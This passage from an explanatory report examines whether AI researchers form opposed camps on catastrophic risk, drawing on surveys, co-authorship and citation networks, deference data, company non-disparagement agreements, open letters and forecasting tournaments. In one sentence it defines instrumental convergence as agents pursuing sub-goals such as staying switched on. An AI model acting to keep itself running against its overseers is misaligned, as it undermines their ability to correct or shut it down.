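Some answers fit poorly with a division of researchers into two opposed camps. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent in the paper's results table), 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. These people presumably think the danger is real but exaggerated.

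#### Familiarity with AI safety

Only 21 per cent of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract goes too far in saying that only 21 per cent had heard of the term. In the detailed results, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

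People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since people who think the risk is silly have little reason to read about it. Reading one of the texts made no statistically clear difference to opinions, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

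The sample is too small to say much about particular groups. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and Field's percentages for each occupation correspond to about 57 academics, 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. People interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to respond.

### Differences between employers

A May 2021 survey suggests that safety researchers disagree with one another, partly along organisational lines. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. In one, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

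Forty-four people replied, giving a median estimate of 30 per cent and a mean of about 40 per cent. The mean was 80 per cent among those who said they worked at MIRI, 21 per cent among those at OpenAI, and 28 per cent among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. Only 27 people named an employer, five of them MIRI, so these averages could easily have been different. We also can't tell from them whether conformity or sorting explains the gap, because worried people may have chosen to work at MIRI.

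A survey of 75 people from the same period, some of them at the same organisations, found a median probability of only 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause. A smaller share of its participants came from MIRI. Its answer menu also had fourteen options below 10 per cent and two above 90 per cent, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

No published survey appears to compare staff at the leading AI companies with academics on the probability of catastrophe. The closest comparisons use "industry", which covers far more than those companies, and they find little difference:

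- AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia in 2023.
- Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the share of people most worried about existential risk in the UCL survey was about the same in both.
- In Field's survey, the average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 out of 5 in industry and 3.27 among academics. The safety researchers averaged 1.57.

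In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond human control and asks the US government to help develop ways to slow it deliberately. The petition shows that many employees are concerned, but not what proportion are, because only people who agreed with it signed. It also didn't collect probability estimates.

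### Two camps or a continuum

Finding camps requires looking at the distribution of individual answers. Two camps would appear as two humps with few people in between, and the humps should remain if the wording or scale changes. The scale matters because 0.01 and 1 per cent almost coincide on an ordinary chart, even though 1 per cent is a hundred times larger.

Averages and measures of spread are not enough to show whether researchers are divided into camps. In Field's survey, the answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. It would have been 2 if half the sample had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so most people were not at the extremes. But two moderate camps, one at "agree" and one at "disagree", would give 1.0, and a single cluster in the middle could easily give 1.1, so we can't tell from the published figure which is closer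 to the truth.

Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people instead of statements. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group, at 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 29 per cent were ambiguous, 21 per cent positive and 10 per cent sceptical. This does not look like two hostile camps, although the survey covered AI's risks and benefits in general. The method also sorts people into groups even when they lie on a continuum.

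Policy questions can make researchers look divided, because any yes-or-no question sorts people into two groups. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Those who favoured this and those who didn't might have nearly identical estimates of the risk. Policy questions are still useful, because Weatherall and O'Connor define a polarised network by what its members do, and supporting a slowdown is closer to an action than estimating a probability is.

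| Data | Can it show wide disagreement? | Can it show two camps? | Can it show that a split lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimates | Yes | No, because people choose whether to speak | Only for the few who repeat their estimates |
| AI Impacts surveys | Yes | Yes, from individual answers but not from medians | For the field as a whole, but not for individuals |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Only about which worries come first | No | No, there was one round |
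| Field | Yes | Yes, if someone grouped the people by their answers | No, there was one round |
| Bensinger's survey | Yes | Barely, with 44 people | No, there was one round |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | No | No |

To show that a split is stable, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly while new evidence arrives, as some forecasting panels do. Even if the answers kept forming two clusters, that would not show that the people in each camp are linked mainly to one another, as the conformity model requires. Co-authorship records capture some of these links, which opinion surveys do not measure.

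## Who works with, cites and defers to whom

A preference for conformity can keep researchers split only if they form cliques with few outside contacts. No published study appears to map both AI researchers' contacts and their estimates of catastrophic risk. But there are records of who writes papers with whom, how often two neighbouring fields mention each other, and whose forecasts people say they rely on.

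### Co-authors in AI safety and AI ethics

The largest study is about the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. Roughly, safety researchers study how to keep advanced systems reliable and under control, while ethics researchers study the harms that existing systems do, such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that contained a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

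Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, papers that score 0 are "pure" ethics, and the rest (9.5 per cent) are mixed. Authors get a label in the same way from all their papers together, and 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed.

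The study defines "safety" broadly. Its safety keywords include existential risk, but also interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness to unfamiliar data, so someone can be a safety author in this study without having any opinion about human extinction. The study counts "explainability" as safety and "transparency" as ethics, although the two words often describe the same aim.

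#### How to measure homophily

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, as the share of co-author ties that join two people from the same field. They found that 83.1 per cent of ties did. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author. The figure for ethics authors was 68.2 per cent.

The overall figure is higher than the other two because a tie between the fields counts once in the overall total but is included in both fields' figures. The three percentages imply that, of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Safety authors therefore stay within their field in 47 of their 64 ties, and ethics authors in 36 of their 53.

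We can use the same numbers to work out what chance would give. A hundred ties have 200 ends, of which 111 belong to safety authors and 89 to ethics authors, or 55.5 and 44.5 per cent. If the ends paired up at random, the share of ties within a field would be:

0.555² + 0.445² ≈ 0.51

So about 49 ties in every 100 would cross between the fields, compared with the 17 that actually do.

This comparison exaggerates the divide, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share papers. Two people whose only publications are the two papers they wrote together get the same label, whatever their interests. Someone who has published only safety papers can't have co-written one with someone who has published only ethics papers. The 17 crossing ties must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the field they lean towards.

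Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and the real homophily was clearly higher. But shuffling also removes the similarity in labels that comes from sharing papers, so the comparison does not correct for it. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers written without the co-author in question.

#### How much depends on a few people

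Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 1 per cent were on 58 per cent. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller write that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are for authors, not papers.

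These figures are less striking than they sound, because in many networks a few well-connected people lie on most of the shortest chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The concentration shows that some people write papers with a great many others, but very little about the divide between the fields.

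Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7 per cent. With those 400 gone, ties between groups fall from 17 to 9 in every 100, so the best-connected authors had a disproportionate share of these ties.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the share of chains that run through the top 1 per cent falls to zero when they remove 100 authors. It falls to zero in their randomised networks too, presumably because the 100 removed include everyone in the top 1 per cent.

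Neither the safety field nor the ethics field looks much like a clique, in which everyone is one step from everyone else. Only 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors were within five steps of each other. The figure was 15 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, slightly lower than the 16.9 per cent for pairs with one author from each field. Any cliques of the kind the conformity model assumes must be much smaller than a field, perhaps the size of a laboratory or team.

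### Co-authors within AI safety

In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science doctoral students mapped who co-authored 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. The students take this as a sign of a densely connected community, but that doesn't follow, because one link is enough to join two cliques. The map contained clusters, with academics and company researchers in different parts of it. Some clustering is unavoidable, since a single paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 ties. The students gave less weight to ties from such papers.

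Most of the people who connect others in the network have worked in more than one place. Authors with several affiliations were fewer than 10 per cent of the total but over 60 per cent of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chains between other people. Most of them had moved in mid-career, often between universities and companies.

In the conformity model, researchers who change employers could end a split between two groups if they had about as many contacts in each, because the pressures to conform would then cancel. Whether they are in this position depends on whether they still care what their former colleagues think, which their publication records cannot show.

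Leading AI companies are the most likely cliques in these data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the 200 papers than any other institutions, but they ranked well below elite universities in centrality, which suggests that their staff write mainly with one another. Google DeepMind looks less insular in conference papers. Of the safety papers that three large machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, 107 had a Google DeepMind author, but DeepMind researchers led only 42 of those, so its staff evidently join many projects that other institutions lead.

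The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the network of institutions. This measure is 0 when ties form without regard to category and 1 when every tie stays within a category. If the categories are types of institution, as their discussion suggests, universities, companies and non-profits work together almost as much as they would by chance. The same formula gives about 0.66 for Roytburg and Miller's two fields, safety and ethics. The comparison is rough because one network links institutions and the other links people, but safety researchers seem less divided from each other by type of employer than they are from ethics researchers.

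Several readers thought 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, has contributed to about 185 papers on its own. The students acknowledge that fellows may list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

### How often the fields mention each other

Researchers can learn from people they never write with, so citations are a better guide than co-authorship to whether evidence reaches other researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints, which is how safety researchers publish much of their work. They used a language model to assess how far each paper engaged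 with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas.

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4 per cent of all papers as "disengaged", a category that also includes papers mentioning the other field only in passing.

They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish researchers who refuse to discuss them from researchers who have no reason to. A paper on bias in facial recognition, for example, has little need to discuss superintelligence. They also don't report how often other pairs of neighbouring fields cite each other, so we can't tell whether 95.4 per cent is unusual.

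The model's scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

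Open hostility was rare in print, with only 32 papers aiming to reject the other field's approach, 26 of them from ethics. Papers that never mention the other field could reflect the total disregard that keeps agents divided in the distrust model, but they could equally reflect researchers working on something else.

Papers that engaged across the fields often discussed catastrophic risk. It came up in 44 per cent of the 59 papers that tried to bridge the fields and 44 per cent of the 32 hostile ones, often with criticism of how people frame it. The papers that discuss it are a good starting point for a researcher looking for evidence that could change minds about catastrophe, but there are only about 40 of them.

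Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, argue that dividing the debate into safety and ethics misdescribes it, because people hold many different combinations of views. Roytburg and Miller's author labels give this weak support. About half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, but one stray keyword is enough to make a record mixed. Still, any study that begins by sorting papers into two fields will find two fields, and it could easily miss a third group or a division within one of them.

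### Whose forecasts people rely on

People may also defer to others, adopting an estimate because of who holds it. In an October 2022 survey about AI timelines (forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive), 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, ranked the three people they deferred to most.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, followed by many people with a few mentions each. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

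Several people had influence and many respondents said they relied on themselves, so this pattern is looser than a star network, in which people learn badly when they want to conform. It is closer to Bala and Goyal's Royal Family network, which can mislead a whole community but produces agreement because it misleads everyone in the same direction.

A lasting split would be more likely if different people followed different leaders. The published charts don't show whether they do, because they give only totals. Respondents could name three people, so their individual answers would show whether those who named Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic, also tended to name Cotra or Christiano.

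The respondents chose to take part, and some may have liked to think of themselves as independent. One wrote afterwards that what they had called their own view came partly from absorbing the beliefs of a group they spent time with. Such a person looks like a separate source but passes on other people's opinions, so anyone who hears several of them agree may count the same opinion more than once.

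A companion post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, urges people to say when they are repeating someone else's forecast. It also notes that because people tend to work in groups, different groups will often assume different timelines, and suggests that this can be good. The benefit resembles the one Zollman found in sparse networks.

No later survey of the same kind seems to exist, and the pattern has probably changed. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, because they have more practical experience with the most capable systems. People who still defer to her on timelines are therefore partly deferring to them.

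### Disagreement among people in the same circles

Whether researchers publish on AI safety or AI ethics does not necessarily show how likely they think catastrophe is. An ethics researcher might think it is unlikely, or might think it is quite likely but that discrimination is happening now and deserves attention first.

Safety researchers also disagree widely with one another. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend an invitation-only meeting on existential risk estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, but the answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people said 70 per cent or more. Most of them would probably count as "safety" in Roytburg and Miller's study, so the divide between safety and ethics cannot explain why their estimates differ. The explanation would have to involve smaller groups, or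 something other than who knows whom.

Co-authorship is a poor guide to the pressure to conform within such groups. A manager, close friend or funder can discourage a researcher from dissenting without writing a paper with them. In the conference papers from 2019 to 2026, for example, safety researchers thanked Open Philanthropy for support in 120 papers and the next most common charitable funder in 10. A map of co-authors would leave out these funding ties, although a researcher who hopes to renew a grant may care more about the funder's opinion than a co-author's.

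## Pressure to conform in AI companies and safety groups

Conformity can keep researchers split only if they care about matching their colleagues, which in the model means that k is above zero. No published study appears to have measured k for AI researchers. Measuring it would require finding out how much expected success a researcher would give up to agree with one more colleague. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from contracts, open letters, resignations and one survey in which safety researchers guessed each other's opinions.

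People at AI companies may also keep quiet because their contracts forbid criticism or because criticism could cost them money. Unlike conformity pressure, such a penalty does not depend on how many colleagues switch. For example, the bridge agent in a clique of six stays with A at k = 0.01 because conformity is worth 0.08 to her, more than B's advantage of 0.05. If two colleagues switch to B, her neighbours are evenly divided, the pressure disappears and she switches too. If k were zero but her contract imposed a penalty worth 0.08 for doing B, she would stay with A however many colleagues switched.

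The switching rule suggests that dissent held back by peer pressure should come in bursts, because each dissenter makes it easier for the next person to dissent. Dissent held back by a contract should appear when the contract stops applying. This comparison is an inference from the rule, not a published result.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and the agreement forbade those who signed from mentioning it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity. It removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

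Anthropic used a milder version. Neel Nanda, who left in mid-2022 after six months there, agreed in exchange for cash not to disparage the company or disclose the agreement. Nanda had no equity to lose and later regretted not thinking harder about declining to sign. Anthropic lifted both restrictions when Nanda asked. Start-ups often put such clauses in severance agreements, so they are weak evidence about AI companies in particular. But they make former employees' comments harder to interpret, since someone who says only bland things about an old employer may be content or may be under contract.

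In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws offered too little help, they said, because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them involved no crime. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up anonymous reporting channels and not retaliate against staff who go public when other channels fail.

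All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter mentions retaliation, which comes from employers. Employees can fear for their jobs even if every colleague privately agrees with them, so the anonymity is evidence of pressure from the employer, not of a wish to match one's peers.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. In the model, this lowers the fixed penalty but does not change k, because colleagues can still think less of a dissenter.

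### Staff letters and resignations

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Strong pressure to conform could explain this near-unanimity, but the employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, and many presumably just wanted Altman back.

Signatures on letters about AI risk show a similar burst. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signers, but nobody from the leadership of those companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, published nine months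 later, had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including 533 from Anthropic staff and 330 from OpenAI staff. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signers.

The two texts proposed different things, so this may not be a case of people speaking up once their colleagues did. Supporting tools that could slow AI development is a much smaller step than supporting a ban. The evidence had also changed, after what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". And when a chief executive signs a letter, employees have less reason to fear that signing will harm their careers, whatever their colleagues think. The times of the signatures might help show whether people were following their peers. If they were, signatures should cluster within teams soon after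 the first member signs.

Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some of them may have signed before they knew their employers approved. By the next day both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The anonymous signers evidently saw some risk in giving their names, but we can't tell whether they worried about colleagues, future employers or strangers on the internet.

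People who resign have less reason to hold back. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In a resignation letter quoted by ArcaMax, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. Sharma also wrote of constant pressure within the organisation to set aside what matters most. The letter comes closer than the other documents to describing pressure at work, but Sharma doesn't explain whether the pressure came from colleagues, managers or the market.

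Jacob Coxon was clearer about the cause, which he saw as competition between companies. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at Anthropic and resigned in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both put beating their rivals ahead of safety (Fortune, 2026).

But competition can resemble conformity. Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would keep racing even if it knew the others would stop. The signers' request for coordination suggests instead that a company would slow down if its rivals did. In that case, it does better by matching them, much as an agent with a positive k does better by matching her neighbours. This pressure might explain why people who think the work is dangerous keep doing it. It can't explain a split between the companies,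 because it pulls them all towards the same action.

Resignations can also make a group more uniform, because the people who leave are often the ones most willing to act on their own beliefs. In Coxon's case, the public reaction may have outweighed this effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk over the following days, which grew when the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

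### What alignment researchers think their colleagues believe

The most useful evidence about safety groups comes from AE Studio, a technology company that also does research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents first rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale, then rated matching statements of the form "I think the community believes X".

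The researchers misjudged their colleagues on several points:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did.
- They thought their colleagues saw safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, whereas most respondents saw no such conflict.
- They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were.

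They were accurate about which research directions their colleagues found promising. A likely reason is that people can see what their colleagues work on, but have to infer their opinions about the future from whoever talks about it most.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a similar error in a parallel survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Respondents predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for AI and other existential risks as a cause, but the actual average was 3.84.

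Mistakes like these can sustain conformity even when most people would like to dissent. Suppose a researcher thinks option B is better than A by 0.05, and she wants her public position to match what her ten colleagues think. Seven of them privately favour B, but she believes seven favour A. At k = 0.01, a surplus of four for A puts a pressure of 0.08 on her, which outweighs the 0.05, so she publicly supports A. If she had known her colleagues' real views, the pressure and the evidence would both have favoured B. If her colleagues make the same mistake, they also support A in public, which seems to confirm everyone's impression of the majority.

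Weatherall and O'Connor's agents can't misjudge the majority, because they match what their neighbours do, which they can see. Publishing an anonymous poll is a simple remedy for this mistake. If misjudging the majority were the main reason people withhold dissent, the results could change what they say very quickly.

The survey does not show that anyone behaved this way. It had no questions about whether people had hidden their opinions or how likely they thought a catastrophe was. If researchers do adjust what they say to fit these mistaken impressions, those who expect AGI later or feel more hopeful would keep quiet, which would make the community sound more alarmed than it is. Concern about what outsiders think can have the opposite effect. One participant in a 2020 survey of safety researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving very high probabilities, for fear of making the community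 look weird, but gave them anyway.

#### Who took part

AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and most of the alignment researchers were under 30. It gave $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant for alignment work. Donations for the survey of alignment researchers came to $3,720, or 93 people, so perhaps a quarter of that sample did not qualify. AE Studio says stricter criteria would not have changed its main results.

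Larger surveys of effective altruists also suggest that the most engaged members put AI risk and other long-term causes first. Respondents may have been predicting the opinions of these members, whom they hear most, rather than those of the average member. Berg replied to criticism of the findings by noting that the differences between predicted and actual answers were highly statistically significant. That makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show whom the respondents had in mind.

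In written answers, some alignment researchers called their community small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers, so it is hard to know how common the complaint was.

### Saying whose estimate it is

Safety researchers have long worried about copying one another's views. In 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggested that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people. It also warned that people who often talk to each other may converge "without good reason".

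Suppose one researcher's own analysis gives a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and another's gives 10 per cent. If each gives the other's view equal weight, both will say 25 per cent, and it will look to an outsider as if they reached the same answer separately. They could show that they didn't by saying whom they defer to, as the post recommends. One forecaster goes further and usually states probabilities close to those held before considering other people's views, to avoid setting off a chain of copying. If both researchers did this, the outsider would hear estimates nearer to 40 and 10, which is more informative. But part of the spread in published estimates then comes from a deliberate habit, and the estimates the same people act on might be closer together.

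People copy in this way because others' views give them information, as in the marble queue, and they would do so even if k were zero. But a community that praises people for forming their own views gives them some reward for standing out, which should lower k.

The norm may be hard to follow. A reader of the post pointed out that someone who hears technical reasons for a forecast may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are deferring to the speaker. Another described "anti-deference", in which people dismiss experts from outside the community, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and may become more confident in the opposite view. Such people can feel independent while agreeing with everyone around them. The harsher version of the distrust model can have much the same effect.

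### Open disagreement

There is a great deal of public dissent among researchers at AI companies and safety groups, which would be unlikely if fear of standing out were strong. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger has publicly given a high estimate of the extinction risk while working at Anthropic. Safety researchers also argue with each other on LessWrong, where some accuse Anthropic of misleading its supporters and others accept many of the same facts but say the critics present them unfairly.

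Much of this is weaker evidence against conformity than it appears, because k measures the wish to match one's own colleagues, and people who criticise another group may agree with everyone in their own. Talking about extinction isn't dissent at the leading companies either. Time reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Better evidence would be an Anthropic employee publicly calling the risk negligible, or saying that the company should stop training new models whatever its rivals did. At MIRI, whose staff gave very high estimates in Bensinger's survey, it might be someone putting the risk at 5 per cent.

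*The MisAnthropic Statement* has the same limitation. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to the organiser's announcement, as described in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), one of the pledges was a unilateral commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly.

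The signers hold very different opinions about AI risk. They include Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain; Geoffrey Irving, who thinks it is about as likely as not; and Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

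By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. People with opposed beliefs signed it, so we can't infer someone's p(doom) from the letters they sign. But none of the signers named on its website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer. Most of them probably risked little disapproval from colleagues by signing. Anthropic's staff had reasons besides peer pressure not to sign. They may have disagreed with the statement, and many presumably held shares in a company about to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

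### Sorting by employer

People may also agree with their colleagues because they chose to work with people who already shared their views. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers who disagreed with its leadership left and founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month.

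Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes a similar point about company leaders, who were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. Alexander is answering the charge that companies talk about extinction to raise their share price, but the argument also counts against the idea that these leaders picked up their worries from colleagues. Alexander adds that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned. Of the 1,580 conference authors in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. This is weaker evidence about ordinary employees, who may have joined with less firm opinions than the founders and been easier to influence.

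Departures can also change the average view at a company without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 people at a company of 100 put the risk at 50 per cent and the other 80 put it at 5 per cent, for an average of 14 per cent. If ten of the worried people resign, the average falls to 10 per cent. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the company's culture had made its staff less worried.

Sorting and conformity can both explain why more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* at Anthropic than at Google, which is far larger. Worried researchers may have been more likely to join Anthropic, or Anthropic's staff may have been more likely to see colleagues sign. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask new recruits for their estimates of AI risk when they arrive and again a year later, both anonymously and under their own names each time. If sorting explains the differences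 between employers, recruits will already differ when they arrive and will change little afterwards. If recruits learn from their new colleagues, both their anonymous and their named answers will change. If they conform, their named answers will move towards their colleagues' view while their anonymous answers stay the same.

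## What happens when disagreeing forecasters exchange arguments

If two groups disagree because they have shared too little evidence, talking should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk to debate it, and a large gap between their views remained both times.

### The 2022 tournament

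In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate short-term predictions about world events in earlier research. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or catastrophic risk in general.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and again in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants argued in writing on an online platform,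 and those whose teammates found their comments most useful won cash prizes. The institute also set aside money to reward accurate short-term forecasts.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6 per cent at the start to 3 per cent by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate, which had been twelve times the superforecasters', was still about eight times as high. Because the superforecasters' median also fell, they had not moved towards the experts.

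Even the experts' shift may have had little to do with persuasion. The discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropouts affected the final figures much, but suggests that experts may have become less worried because of news that AI safety was getting more attention.

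The quality of the debate also varied. Karger, who read it as it happened, thought some exchanges were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing". Sometimes an expert would cite an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. These discussions made no progress because the expert was deferring to someone the superforecaster had no particular reason to trust. One participant suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", although another felt hardly any connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

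Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when nobody will soon find out who was right. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. This is weak evidence of bias, since someone who sincerely expects the danger to come later would make the same forecasts. The worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were, much as AE Studio's alignment researchers misjudged their colleagues.

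### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament said that participants had not engaged with each other enough, and that it had left out the people best able to argue that AI is dangerous. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to fix both problems in a smaller project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds.

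The sceptical group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group had 11 members, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They began looking for this group by asking for names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

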